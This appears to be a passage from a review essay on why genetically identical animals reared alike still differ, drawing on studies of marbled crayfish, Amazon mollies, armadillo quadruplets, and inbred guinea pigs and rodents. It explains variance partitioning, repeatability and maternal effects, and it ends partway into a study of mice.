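# Developmental noise and behavioral individuality among genetically identical organisms

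## What remains when genes and environment are the same

In *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype in the same environment by developmental variation*, Vogt, Huber and colleagues (2008) describe eight genetically identical marbled crayfish that hatched from one clutch and shared an aquarium with more food than they could eat. The first spawned at 157 days of age and the last at 531. In bare tanks, sisters of equal size became either dominant animals or slower-growing subordinates over about a month.

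Biologists usually explain differences in body and behavior among animals of one species by the genes the animals inherit and the environment in which they grow up. Experimenters can hold both nearly constant by rearing isogenic animals, which have practically the same genome, under the same conditions. Some isogenic animals belong to species that reproduce by cloning, and others come from lines produced by long inbreeding. Members of one clone, usually from the same clutch or litter, are clone-mates. Isogenic animals reared alike still come to differ, and many of the differences last. Biologists use the term developmental noise for differences that arise by chance during development and that neither genes nor any known difference in environment explains. Behavioral individuality is variation, from this or any other source, in the form of behavioral differences that persist when the same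 individuals are measured again.

### Dividing up the variance

Quantitative genetics, the branch of biology that apportions differences in measurable traits among their causes, works with variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the group average. Variance is convenient because the contributions of independent causes simply add up. In the oldest and plainest version there are two of them:

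total variance = genetic variance + environmental variance

The genetic variance within a clone is zero or nearly zero. If its members also grow up in the same surroundings, there is no environmental variance either, and they should be alike. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, set out this prediction and tested it on the Amazon molly, an all-female fish that reproduces clonally. Contrary to the prediction, lasting differences between individuals made up roughly 30 percent of the variance in how far the fish swam, even though they had lived in separate, closely matched compartments since birth.

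Whether such a result refutes the two-part account depends on what "environment" means. Honegger and de Bivort (2018), in *Stochasticity, individuality and behavior*, point out that geneticists calculate the environmental term in this equation by subtracting the genetic part from the total, so any cause that parents do not pass on to their offspring is environmental by definition. A chance event inside an embryo then counts as environmental, just as temperature and food do. Under this definition, no difference between clone-mates could refute the account. The account makes a prediction only if "environment" means surroundings that an experimenter can identify and match, and in that sense the clonal fish contradict it.

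A more useful partition gives chance a term of its own:

total variance = genetic variance + environmental variance + developmental noise + measurement error

Genetic variance comes from differences in inherited DNA. Environmental variance, as defined here, comes from known differences in surroundings, such as warmer water or a poorer diet. Developmental noise is the variance due to chance in development, which the physiologist Klaus Gärtner called a "third component" beside genes and environment. Measurement error is the variance introduced by measuring, such as when someone misreads a ruler or a camera loses track of the animal. For behavior, it also includes the effects of temporary changes in the animal's state. A fish that is hungry or startled on one day will score above or below its usual level, which affects the calculation in the same way as a misread ruler.

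The four terms add up only if the causes act independently. Fuller versions of the equation include another term for genotypes that respond differently to the same surroundings, which drops out for a single clone under a single set of conditions. Genes and surroundings also influence how strongly chance affects the finished animal, as Klingenberg (2019) explains in *Phenotypic Plasticity, Developmental Instability, and Robustness*, so an estimate of the noise term applies only to the clone and conditions in which it was measured.

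### Lasting differences and passing ones

For clone-mates in matched surroundings the equation shrinks to noise plus error. A single measurement of each animal yields only the sum of the two. To pull them apart, an experimenter has to measure the same animals repeatedly and compare two spreads. The among-individual variance is the spread of the individuals' own averages around the group average, and the within-individual variance is the spread of one individual's repeated scores around its own average, including measurement error. Repeatability relates the one to the other:

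repeatability = among-individual variance ÷ (among-individual variance + within-individual variance)

It runs from 0, where no lasting differences exist, to 1, where every animal gets the same score each time.

Suppose a laboratory films many genetically identical fish in an open tank on several days and records how many meters each one swims. The fish's individual averages have a variance of 3, and each fish's daily distances vary around its own average with a variance of 7. Repeatability, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between fish, is therefore 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 0.3. The other 0.7 comes from day-to-day variation within each fish.

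If the laboratory had filmed each fish only once, it could have measured only the total variance of 10. It could not have distinguished this clone from one in which every fish has the same average and all the variation comes from day-to-day fluctuations, because the total could be 10 there too. Filming on more days also gives a more precise estimate of each fish's average. If the daily fluctuations are independent, averaging over four days divides the within-individual variance by four, from 7 to 1.75, and the repeatability of the four-day averages rises to 3 ÷ 4.75, or about 0.63. Bierbach and colleagues therefore tested every fish four times.

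A repeatability of 0.3 is ordinary for behavior. Laskowski, Bell and Stamps (2021), in *Evolution and Development of Individual Behavioral Variation*, cite a meta-analysis of 759 published estimates from 98 species, in which the average was 0.37. Because repeatability is a ratio, variances of 3 among individuals and 7 within them give the same value as variances of 30 and 70, and a better camera will raise it without any change in the animals. The two variances themselves are a better guide to whether one group is more individual than another.

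The interval between measurements matters too. Honegger and de Bivort count as individuality only what persists on the timescale of a lifetime. They exclude traits that fluctuate if every animal passes through the same range in the long run. A fish that is lively one week and sluggish the next would look like a distinct individual in any test that lasted a few days. The four trials with the Amazon mollies took place on alternate days, so by themselves they show persistence over about a week.

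Revealing developmental noise requires both high repeatability and differences between clone-mates, because either can have another cause. In an ordinary population, animals may behave consistently because each has its own genes, and clone-mates may differ on a given day because one of them is hungry. In the invented clone of fish, two scores from the same fish correlate at 0.3, while scores from different clone-mates correlate at zero, so once the group average is known, one fish's score doesn't help predict its sister's. If the genome and the known surroundings had fixed how active each fish usually is, a sister's score would be as good a predictor as the fish's own score from another day. The difference between the two correlations is the share of the variance that comes from consistent differences between individuals and that neither genes nor known surroundings explain. In an experiment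 with several clones or several tanks, clone-mates will resemble each other somewhat because of what they share, so this difference will be correspondingly smaller than the repeatability.

### Plasticity, mutation and maternal effects

Clone-mates can also differ for reasons other than noise. The one most easily confused with noise is plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to develop differently in different environments. Klingenberg distinguishes the two using the idea of a target phenotype, the body or behavior expected from a given genotype in a given environment if chance played no part. Plasticity changes the target itself. If warmer water produces larger animals, for example, the effect is repeatable, and a biologist can plot expected size against temperature. Noise makes individuals deviate from the target, each in its own direction, and knowing the temperature does not help predict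 by how much.

Klingenberg reserves "noise" for the random events inside developing tissue and calls the resulting deviations "developmental instability". Kiskowski, Glimm and colleagues (2019), in *Isolating and quantifying the role of developmental noise in generating phenotypic variation*, apply "noise" to the differences in outcome, a wider usage that fits the variance equation. Many of the molecules that steer development exist in only a few copies per cell, and genes tend to produce their transcripts in irregular bursts, so timing and quantities vary randomly from cell to cell. Nobody can infer the amount of this molecular noise from the finished animal because, as Klingenberg notes, the same spread of outcomes could come from a great deal of noise that the embryo mostly dampens or from very little that it amplifies. Kiskowski and colleagues suspect that studies tend to underestimate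 the influence of noise because organisms have mechanisms that stabilize their development.

New mutations are a second rival explanation, because copying errors arise in every generation and a clone-mate that inherits one differs genetically from its sisters. Experimenters reduce the risk by comparing animals from a single clutch and checking stretches of DNA that mutate easily. Vogt and colleagues found identical patterns in 21 crayfish at two such places in the genome, which is good evidence that the animals are clones but doesn't rule out mutations elsewhere. Experimenters can also breed an unusual animal. Its offspring should tend to share the unusual trait if the cause is a mutation in its eggs or sperm, but should vary around the clone's average, like any other member's offspring, if the cause was noise.

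Mutations in the cells of the body are harder to classify because they change DNA but arise at random within one body, and the next generation does not inherit them unless they are in the eggs or sperm. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024), in *What makes each of us unique?*, cite counts of 200 to 400 such mutations in the precursors of nerve cells by the 20th week of gestation. Honegger and de Bivort list these mutations among the possible sources of chance individuality. In practice, their effects are included in the noise term unless someone sequences the tissue.

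Mothers can also cause differences among offspring, for instance through the amount of yolk they put into an egg. Such maternal effects often act on a whole brood, and careful experimental design can control for those shared effects. Bierbach and colleagues bred only from mothers that were sisters from one brood, and they divided each new brood equally among their treatments. Knowing which mother a fish came from then added little to their statistical model. This design does not control for differences within a brood, where one egg may get slightly more yolk than the next. Mothers may even affect how much their offspring vary. In the study by Vogt and colleagues, the young of one crayfish seemed more variable in length and in one type of sense organ than the young of other mothers with the same genome.

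Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA that change a gene's activity without changing its sequence. They are often listed among the possible sources of differences between genetically identical organisms, but they may themselves result from chance, the surroundings or the mother. Finding such a mark would therefore show how a difference persists, but not yet where it came from.

### The unmeasured environment

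Differences in surroundings too small for anyone to have noticed are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because no two animals can occupy the same place at the same time. In the molly experiment, the water temperature varied by no more than 1 °C in weekly measurements, but Bierbach and colleagues concede that individual fish may have met slightly different smells or a different distribution of prey. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, a study of isogenic fruit flies, says that the ultimate source of the flies' individuality "remains a mystery", with candidates ranging from the thermal jostling of molecules to the exact level to which someone filled the culture vial.

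Tiny initial differences might matter if behavior feeds back on experience. A fish that finds food a moment sooner on its first day may explore a little more on the second, find more food as a result, and develop differently from its sister. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* concludes that even minute genetic or environmental differences can have profound consequences. *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* reports that isogenic animals in a shared environment became more different from one another with every decision they made. Once an animal begins to choose its own experiences, internal chance and external circumstance can no longer be sharply separated, even in principle.

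Biologists also disagree about how to classify the effects of unmeasured environmental differences. Vogt and colleagues admit that they could never totally exclude such effects, and they count them as developmental variation. Klingenberg counts any response to a small local difference as plasticity, whether or not anyone has measured the difference. Two researchers could therefore agree on all the data from an experiment and still report different amounts of noise. Klingenberg describes a study of irises in which Tucić and colleagues recorded the compass direction that each petal and other flower part faced. Direction accounted for between 7.3 and 12.8 percent of the variation in shape within flowers, probably because the southern side gets more sun. Without a record of direction, that portion would have looked like noise.

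Several designs for rearing experiments reduce hidden differences in environment, but only a computer simulation can exclude them entirely. Kiskowski and colleagues simulated the spots on leopard geckos' heads with equations in which interacting chemicals form patterns. They kept every parameter fixed, to represent one genotype in one environment, and changed only the small random disturbances at the start. The spots came out differently each time, even though the program contained no hidden differences in environment. However, the amount of variation depended on which equations they chose, and the real chemistry of gecko skin is unknown.

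Another approach compares repeated parts of one animal. The left and right legs share a genome and, in an animal that moves about, very nearly the same surroundings. *Capturing and analyzing pattern diversity* divides the average difference between the two front legs of one gecko by the average difference between the front legs of different geckos. The ratio would be 0 if noise played no part in the pattern and 1 if noise accounted for all the variation. It was 0.55 with one measure of difference and 0.16 with another, so noise contributes by either measure, but the estimated size of its contribution depends heavily on which measure is used.

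Behavior has no left and right copies to compare, so researchers have to control the rearing conditions instead. Raising animals alone from birth rules out fights and competition for food as causes of the differences. Clonal fish already behave differently on their first day of life, when they have had little time to accumulate experience. Nine-banded armadillos, which always bear genetically identical young, usually four at a time, allow a similar control before birth because the four embryos share one placenta. Leao and colleagues propose splitting such litters after birth and raising the halves differently, which would show how much later surroundings add to the differences.

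Experimenters can also make the environment more uniform and see whether the differences between animals disappear. In the odor-preference study, fruit flies in standardized conditions showed less individuality than flies in enriched ones, but a substantial amount remained. This remaining individuality is an upper limit on how much internal chance contributes under those conditions, because it also includes the effects of any environmental differences the experimenters failed to remove.

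## Animals that reproduce as clones: crayfish, fish and armadillos

Marbled crayfish, Amazon mollies and nine-banded armadillos all produce genetically identical young in nature. A marbled crayfish develops from an unfertilized egg. An Amazon molly's eggs need sperm to start developing, but the father's DNA does not become part of the embryo. An armadillo mates normally, and the fertilized egg then splits into four embryos.

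### How far crayfish from one clutch diverge

The marbled crayfish appeared in the German aquarium trade in the mid-1990s. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Nature Versus Nurture?* (2020), the biologist Günter Vogt said that every marbled crayfish alive today descends from a single animal. A female lays 50 to 400 eggs at a time and carries them under her abdomen, where the hatchlings spend their first two stages. Crayfish grow by molting, and each cast-off shell preserves a record of the animal's sense organs at that age.

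Vogt and colleagues bred their laboratory stock of marbled crayfish from one individual, and their DNA test of two places in the genome gave identical results for the animals tested. To check whether siblings always match at these places, they also tested 20 siblings from a brood of a closely related crayfish that reproduces sexually. At one of the two places, 11 of the siblings had two matching copies and 9 had two different ones, whereas every marbled crayfish had the same pair of different copies.

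Crayfish of all ages ate the same pellets, always in excess, and one experienced person took all the measurements of bodies and life histories. Vogt and colleagues mainly compared animals from the same clutch. They used only clutches whose embryos had developed at the same pace and excluded those that had developed unevenly under the same conditions, so the published ranges omit some of the earliest variation.

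Batch-mates developed at a similar pace until they began to eat. In one brood, the young lived on yolk through the first two stages and all finished them within a few days of each other. The third stage, when feeding starts, took the fastest animal 10 days and the slowest 27. Siblings raised alone in the wells of a plastic plate varied to a similar degree, so competition for food cannot be the whole reason. By day 164, the heaviest member of one group reared together weighed about twenty times as much as the lightest. Vogt and colleagues suspect that the animals differed in how much and how often they ate, and perhaps slightly in metabolism, and that the effects accumulated.

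Sense organs varied much less. Vogt and colleagues counted the smell-detecting hairs on the antennae and the taste-detecting bristles on the front legs of 182 juveniles. For both counts, and for the length of the shell over the head and thorax, roughly two thirds of batch-mates at the same stage were within about 5 percent of the typical value. The comparison was between animals at the same molting stage, whatever their age, so it excludes differences in growth speed, which were large.

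The counts fit poorly with the idea that such differences come from yolk. If an egg with more yolk produced a juvenile that was ahead in everything, all the traits should rise together. Juveniles with many taste bristles for their batch and stage did tend to be longer and to have more smell hairs, but length and the number of smell hairs were unrelated. Vogt and colleagues concluded that no single cause could account for the variation. They do consider yolk a possible reason for the differences between batch averages, along with feeding and each group's behavior.

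The most extreme differences were in color. All of the several hundred crayfish that Vogt and colleagues examined were marbled, and each had its own pattern. The genome apparently determines that a crayfish will be marbled but not how its pigment cells are arranged. Daughters' patterns did not resemble their mother's, and an animal's left and right sides did not match. The individual pattern was already visible in hatchlings, and in adults it remained recognizable through as many as eight molts. Since hatchlings have not yet eaten or fought, food and social rank cannot have produced these differences. Vogt and colleagues prefer to explain them by a chemical process like the one in the simulations of gecko spots.

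The figures for life span and reproduction are harder to interpret because they come from the eight sisters that shared an aquarium and so were not independent cases. Five died naturally, at ages from 437 to 910 days, and the researchers killed the other three on day 626 to measure their DNA. By day 430 one sister had produced 219 young that reached independence, while two others had not yet spawned. These differences are large in evolutionary terms, but if one sister suppressed the growth or breeding of others, a small initial difference in one animal would show up in the records of several.

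### Rank among siblings of equal size

To observe how rank emerges, Vogt and colleagues put groups of five freshly molted siblings, matched for size and not yet aggressive toward one another, into small tanks without shelter, and repeated this three times. Over the next 34 days, each group sorted itself into one dominant animal, one or two below it, and two or three subordinates. The sorting began at the stage when the claws harden enough for fighting. No hierarchy this pronounced formed in tanks with shelters.

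In sexually reproducing crayfish, dominant animals are usually thought to grow faster because they have genes for aggression or for better use of food, but this explanation cannot apply within a clone. The subordinates were not starving either, since their stomachs, visible through the transparent skin, showed that they fed regularly. Vogt and colleagues propose that a slight initial difference in physiology or behavior reinforced itself: an animal that wins one encounter behaves more aggressively in the next, and its hormones, metabolism and eventually its brain change accordingly. They cite other researchers' finding that precursors of brain cells survive better in dominant crayfish than in subordinate ones. A later section discusses models that show when such self-reinforcement can work. The crayfish experiment did not measure this process, but it shows that siblings with the same genes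 and the same starting size can end up in very different positions, although any group that forms a ranking must have some animal at the top.

The rest of the behavioral evidence from the crayfish is anecdotal. Some batch-mates molted in the morning and others in the evening or at night. Most rested upright under their shelters, but a few always lay on their backs. Some mothers removed decaying eggs from the clutch, while others left them. Vogt and colleagues call these differences "quite obvious", but they published neither counts nor repeated scores, so nobody can calculate their repeatability. The observations give researchers good reason to look for behavioral individuality in crayfish, though they are weak evidence of how much there is.

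### Fish with and without company

The Amazon molly is better suited to behavioral studies because its young need no parental care and can live alone from the day of birth. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Finally Know How an All-Female Fish Keeps Cloning Itself*, the species arose more than 100,000 years ago from a cross between an Atlantic molly and a sailfin molly. As a hybrid, it has two distinct sets of chromosomes. Unlike many inbred laboratory animals, it is therefore not at obvious risk of poor health from two copies of the same defective gene.

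To test whether social contact creates individuality, Bierbach and colleagues took 12 newborns from each brood and divided them among three treatments. Four lived alone from birth, four lived together for 7 days before separation, and four lived together for 28 days. Sponge walls then kept the fish apart but let water and smells through. At seven weeks, each fish took four five-minute swimming tests in an unfamiliar round tank.

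| Time spent with siblings | Fish tested | Among-individual variance | Within-individual variance | Repeatability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 0.35 (0.13–0.52) |
| 7 days | 31 | 18.0 | 30.9 | 0.35 (0.13–0.57) |
| 28 days | 32 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.29 (0.09–0.51) |

The repeatabilities barely differ. Both variances tended to be lower in the fish that had spent longest with other fish, so their ratio hardly changed. The intervals overlap so widely that these lower variances may be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of social life in either direction.

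The lack of a clear effect in mollies is compatible with the hierarchies seen in crayfish. Vogt and colleagues observed crayfish living together, whereas each molly swam alone, at least three weeks after it had last been in a group. Social position could matter a great deal within a group but have little lasting effect on how far a fish swims by itself.

One weakness is that the statistical model had a term for the mother but none for the tank. Each tank held four siblings from the same treatment, in separate compartments. If one tank was slightly noisier or cleaner than another, the model could have counted that shared effect as a difference between individuals.

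### The first day of life

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, filmed mollies from birth to find out when they became different, which testing at seven weeks cannot show. Caretakers netted the fish on the morning they were born and moved each to its own compartment, where a camera took a picture every three seconds for 11 hours a day. All the compartments shared the same circulating water. The researchers obtained complete ten-week records for 26 fish from eight mothers, with up to 924,000 pictures of each fish.

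The fish already differed consistently on the first day. Repeatability was 0.65 for median hourly swimming speed (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.80) and 0.80 for distance from the walls. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.3 from the earlier experiment, because an hourly median smooths out the moment-to-moment changes that affect a five-minute test, and all the first-day scores come from one 11-hour stretch. A newborn frightened by the net might stay still all day, which could be mistaken for a lasting individual difference.

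A passing fright would not explain why fish that swam fast in their first week still tended to do so in their tenth. The differences between individuals seen on the first day also grew. Laskowski and colleagues found that the fish's predicted speeds diverged over time, and repeatability rose as they did. A fish's rank became steadier too. Its speed several weeks ahead was easier to predict from its behavior later in the experiment than from its behavior in the first three weeks.

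Something before or very shortly after birth must have created that starting point. Mollies give birth near dawn, and the newborns spent some time together before anyone moved them, so Laskowski and colleagues concede that different experiences in those hours could have made their behavior diverge. Differences inside the mother could also be responsible. Amazon mollies do not feed their embryos through a placenta, but eggs may differ in yolk or hormones, and embryos may meet slightly different conditions depending on where they lie. Body length did not explain how fast a newborn swam, which counts somewhat against yolk if a richer egg produces a larger fish, but hormones could alter behavior without altering size. Developmental noise is another possible cause, and the experiment cannot separate its effects from those of the others.

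### Predators and the influence of the mother

A larger experiment suggests that the mother has a much greater influence. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (*Born this way*) tracked 107 Amazon mollies from 13 mothers through their first 28 days. They divided each brood between two water systems. One contained a cichlid, a predatory fish that the young mollies could smell but not see. Twice a week the researchers fed the cichlid a small molly of another species, so that the water also carried the alarm chemicals that injured fish release.

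Repeatability increased to a similar degree in exposed and control fish. Exposure therefore made the fish neither more alike, as it should if survival near a predator requires one particular way of behaving, nor more different, as it might if there are several ways to stay safe. The only effect on variability was that individual exposed fish were less consistent in how they used the refuge, a pipe, during a day. On average, exposed fish also swam somewhat more slowly and spent more time near the refuge. These average effects were in the direction one would expect from fear, but the exposed fish all shared one water system and the controls another, so some other difference between the systems could have contributed.

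For each behavior, Gallagher and colleagues calculated how much of the total variance came from differences between mothers' broods, how much from lasting differences between fish within a brood, and how much from changes in each fish's behavior.

| Source of variance | Swimming speed | Use of the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 66% | 2% |
| Individual, within a brood | 6% | 27% |
| Within an individual (the remainder) | 28% | 71% |

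Most of the apparent individuality in swimming speed was therefore resemblance among sisters. Mother and individual together account for 72 percent of the variation, so an analysis that ignored mothers would have reported a repeatability of about 0.72. With the mother's share removed, lasting differences between individuals account for 6 of the remaining 34 percentage points, a repeatability of about 0.18. For refuge use, the mother hardly matters, and repeatability is about 0.28 with or without her share. Since a brood shares its mother, only differences within a brood can be evidence of chance in an individual embryo's development. By that standard, refuge use shows considerable individuality over the month and swimming speed rather little.

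Laskowski and colleagues found no sign of a maternal effect on swimming speed in the 2022 experiment. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that their own study, with more mothers and more fish, could better separate the mother's effect from differences between individuals. The method may also have contributed, because the 2022 analysis tested whether adding the mother improved a model that already gave every fish its own average, which includes whatever sisters have in common. Over the ten weeks, adding only the mother improved the model's fit score from 3,667 to 2,823 (lower is better), compared with 2,474 for a model that included the individual fish. Sorting 26 fish into eight families would improve the fit somewhat by chance, but a maternal effect remains possible. On the first day alone, adding the mother helped much less, lowering the score from 612 to 548, compared with 335 for the individual.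 A possible maternal effect is therefore a weaker objection to the evidence for individuality at birth than to the evidence for its later growth.

The mothers' contribution is unknown. Their own swimming speed did not predict that of their young, which suggests an influence through the egg, such as yolk, hormones or chemical marks on DNA. Sisters may also have been alike because they were born on the same day. Broods arrived throughout the year, and Gallagher and colleagues allowed for four seasonal groups in their analysis of speed, but conditions could still have changed from week to week within a season.

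Inherited mutations would produce the same pattern, because a clonal mother passes on nearly her entire genome. *This all-female fish species reproduces without sex by cloning itself*, an article in Refractor, describes a genome study which found that Amazon mollies have mutated faster than their two parent species. The study also found widespread gene conversion, in which one chromosome's version of a stretch of DNA overwrites the other's. Members of one clonal line can therefore become genetically different over generations. But a mutation present in all of a mother's cells should also affect her own behavior, so the lack of resemblance between mothers and young is evidence against such mutations. That evidence is weak, because Gallagher and colleagues tracked the mothers as adults and the young as juveniles.

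The maternal effect may also have begun by chance. The mothers belonged to one clonal line and had grown up in similar conditions, so the differences between them may have come from noise in their own development and reached their offspring through the eggs. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes a project, led by Laskowski, that tests how a mother's experience of predation risk affects her clonal offspring. The results should show how far known events in a mother's life explain the differences between broods.

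*Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation* describes another experiment with young mollies and a live predator. Fish in the control group became less alike over time in how long they fed, but more alike in how active they were. Fish that grew up with the predator showed neither change and tended overall to behave more like one another than the controls did. The predator made the fish less active on average, as Gallagher and colleagues also found, but its effect on individuality was different from the one they reported. The control fish's convergence in activity also shows that differences between clone-mates do not always widen with age, although the 2022 experiment alone might suggest that they do.

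### Armadillos and the timing of chance events

Experiments on fish can date the first differences in behavior to the day of birth, but they cannot show what happened before then. Armadillos can be used to study earlier events, because some random events in an early mammalian embryo leave a permanent trace in the activity of its genes. A female mammal has two X chromosomes, one from each parent. Early in development, each cell shuts one of them down at random, and all its descendants keep the same one shut. The adult is a patchwork of cells that use the mother's X and cells that use the father's.

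The proportions of the patchwork reveal roughly how many cells there were when the choice was made. If N cells each choose by the equivalent of a coin flip and then contribute equally to the body, the share that uses the mother's X will average one half, with a typical deviation of

standard deviation = 1 ÷ (2 × √N)

With 25 cells, the standard deviation of the share is 10 percentage points, so shares of 40 or 60 percent would be common. With 10,000 cells it is 0.5 percentage points, and all the siblings would have shares very close to 50 percent. A wide spread among identical siblings therefore means that the choice occurred when there were few cells.

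Ballouz, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *The transcriptional legacy of developmental stochasticity*, applied this reasoning to five sets of armadillo quadruplets, three of them female. They drew blood from each animal at three times and measured how active each copy of a gene was. In the 12 females, the more active X accounted for between 52 and 63 percent of the activity, which is consistent with about 25 cells each having silenced one X. Correcting for sequencing bias gave a plausible range of 10 to 100 cells. At that stage the embryo has not yet visibly split into four, so the quadruplets probably differ partly because each grew from a different small group of cells that had already silenced one X.

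The other chromosomes have no such switch, but single genes on them might develop a similar imbalance. Comparing a gene's two copies has an advantage over comparing its total activity because both copies are in the same cells. A change in diet or health should therefore affect them about equally, while a random event that altered one copy early on would leave a lasting bias toward the other. Ballouz and colleagues picked out genes whose imbalance ranked the four siblings in the same order at two of the blood samplings, then used those genes to identify the siblings at the remaining one. Guessing would identify one of the four correctly on average. Using genes on the X chromosome, they correctly identified an average of 2.56 of the four siblings in female litters, and using genes on the other chromosomes, they identified an average of 2.2 in litters of either sex.

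About 700 genes outside the X chromosome showed strong imbalances. Ballouz and colleagues estimate that these arose when there were a few hundred cells, assuming they all arose at about the same time. This estimate doesn't identify the developmental stage exactly, because blood descends from a small pool of founding cells, and a few hundred cells in that pool could belong to a later stage than a few hundred cells in the whole embryo.

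The siblings' surroundings were less uniform than those of the fish. From four or five months of age, each animal shared a cage with only one of its three siblings. The colony is kept for leprosy research, and two of the five litters were infected after the first blood sample. Because all comparisons were within litters, and between two copies of a gene in the same blood, these conditions are less of a problem than they would be for a comparison of body weight or behavior. Having only five litters is a more serious limitation. The imbalanced genes mostly differed between litters, and Ballouz and colleagues cannot tell whether the litters really differed or whether the method detected a different part of a common pattern in each.

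The effect is small. The overall gene activity of two siblings correlated at about 0.99, compared with at least 0.95 for any two armadillos in the study. An earlier version of the work, which Quanta Magazine reported on, attributed roughly 10 percent of total variation among the animals to developmental noise. It also described a litter in which the activity of muscle-growth genes varied and the siblings differed noticeably in size, though this is a correlation in four animals.

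Ballouz and colleagues modeled how an early imbalance could affect the whole animal. Suppose an animal inherits one faulty and one working copy of a gene, and one working copy is normally enough. The animal could still fall ill if chance in the early embryo favored the faulty copy in most cells. In the model, when the faulty version makes up one in a thousand copies in the population, this kind of bad luck causes more cases of illness than inheriting two faulty copies does. It causes almost none of the cases when the faulty version is common.

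No comparable result exists yet for armadillo behavior. Ballouz and colleagues studied blood, and Leao and colleagues propose comparing siblings' brains in future research. Each quadruplet has its own umbilical cord, so researchers will also have to consider whether the shared placenta supplies all four equally.

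## Inbred laboratory mammals and crickets: how large the unexplained share is

Few animals clone themselves, but breeders can make other species almost as uniform by mating brothers with sisters for many generations. An animal inherits two copies of most genes, one from each parent. When the parents are siblings, both copies sometimes descend from a single copy in a grandparent, so an inbred line gradually loses the genetic variety of its founders. After about twenty generations, nearly all its members carry the same matching pair of nearly every gene. Researchers can then compare the inbred line with genetically varied animals of the same species, which is impossible in an all-clonal species, and see how much of the usual variation remains without genetic differences.

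### Wright's guinea pigs

The United States Department of Agriculture began inbreeding guinea pigs in 1906, an experiment the geneticist Sewall Wright described in *The Effects of Inbreeding and Crossbreeding on Guinea Pigs* (1922). Breeders started 35 families and, in all but one, mated only brothers with sisters. Most of the families descended entirely from 54 animals that had survived a disease outbreak in 1897. The breeders chose vigorous animals and ignored coat markings, yet the families came to look very different. Coats averaged about 20 percent white in two families and about 90 percent in two others, and Wright could usually tell at a glance which family a new litter belonged to.

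Those family averages were inherited, but individual guinea pigs within a family still differed in their spots. Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in spotting came from heredity. In *The Relative Importance of Heredity and Environment in Determining the Piebald Pattern*, Wright (1920) applied path analysis, a method he had recently invented, which uses correlations between relatives to estimate the strength of causes that nobody can measure directly.

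Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs the calculation. Wright assumed that a guinea pig's pattern had three independent causes: its heredity, the environment it shared with its litter-mates, and a remainder that he took to be mostly irregularity in development. If h, e and d stand for the strengths of these causes, their squares are the shares of the variance that each one explains, and the shares must add up to the whole:

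h² + e² + d² = 1

Correlations between relatives supply the missing information. Litter-mates resemble each other because they have the same parents and because they share an environment. Under random mating, and if the effects of genes simply add up, Mendel's laws imply that the first of these contributes half the hereditary share:

correlation between litter-mates = ½h² + e²

A parent and its offspring are as closely related as litter-mates but did not grow up in the same litter, so their correlation is ½h². Doubling this correlation gives the share due to heredity, and subtracting it from the litter-mates' correlation gives the share due to the common environment. Subtracting both shares from 1 gives the share attributed to irregular development.

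In the random-bred stock, Wright attributed 42.2 percent of the variation to heredity and 57.5 percent to irregular development, which leaves 0.3 percent for the shared environment. By the formulas above, these shares correspond to correlations of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between litter-mates. The environmental share is the difference between these correlations, so a small error in either would change it many times over. The developmental share is much less sensitive to such errors.

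The unexplained share is a remainder, though, so it could include things other than developmental noise. It would include mistakes in grading the coats and any difference in conditions between two embryos in one womb. It would also include some genetic effects, because certain combinations of genes strongly influence an animal but break up when it breeds, and so do little to make its offspring resemble it.

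The long-inbred family is a check on whether hidden genetic effects made up most of the remainder, because such effects should largely disappear among animals with nearly the same genes. Wright found that heredity accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the inbred family, while irregular development accounted for about 92 percent. Development's share rose because the hereditary variation had gone, not necessarily because development had become more irregular. If development contributed the same amount of variance in both groups, the total variance in the inbred family would be about 62 percent of that in the random-bred stock (57.5 ÷ 0.92).

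Spots also form before birth, so nothing that happened to a guinea pig afterward can explain them. Body weight and behavior, which later researchers studied, are harder to interpret because food, companions and experience affect them throughout life.

### Gärtner's third component

By the second half of the twentieth century, laboratories were trying to make their rats and mice as alike as possible. They used inbred strains and gave the animals uniform diets and cages. In his 1990 paper, *A third component causing random variability beside environment and genotype*, Klaus Gärtner tried to explain why the effort had only limited success.

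Leao and colleagues summarize more than two decades of Gärtner's experiments on body and organ weights in rats, mice and cattle. Gärtner created identical twins by dividing embryos at the eight-cell stage, then transferred the two halves to different surrogate mothers so that he could separate the effect of the womb from that of the embryo. Between 70 and 80 percent of the variance in body weight remained unexplained after he accounted for genes and shared environment. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, put the unexplained share at about 70 percent for highly inbred rats, and they credit Gärtner with urging biologists to stop explaining variation by genes and environment alone.

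The spread of body weights had hardly shrunk as laboratories became more uniform. It should have shrunk if uncontrolled differences in surroundings had caused the leftover variance. Gärtner therefore proposed the third component.

Gärtner concluded that his third component acts at or before fertilization, perhaps through differences in the contents of the eggs. Twins made by dividing an embryo come from one egg, whereas ordinary litter-mates of an inbred strain come from separate eggs, so a difference that already exists between eggs will make litter-mates unlike each other but affect both twins in the same way. Leao and colleagues interpret the third component more broadly, as the accumulated effect of chance throughout development.

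The two interpretations imply different amounts of developmental noise in the leftover variance. Eggs may differ by chance, but also because of the mother's age or condition, or their position in her ovary. The 70 to 80 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on noise than as a measurement.

Inbreeding removes genetic variance from the total and so raises the share of everything else, as it did in Wright's guinea pigs. A large share for chance in an inbred strain therefore doesn't show that chance explains most of the variation in body weight among animals in general. Suppose chance contributes 7 units of variance in an inbred strain and the environment contributes 3, so that chance accounts for 70 percent of the total. In a genetically varied population with 10 further units of genetic variance, the same 7 units would account for 35 percent.

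### Mice in a shared enclosure

An animal's behavior helps determine what happens to it next. Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, followed this process in 40 inbred mice that lived together for about three months in a large enclosure with many things to explore. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and antennas around the enclosure recorded where it went.

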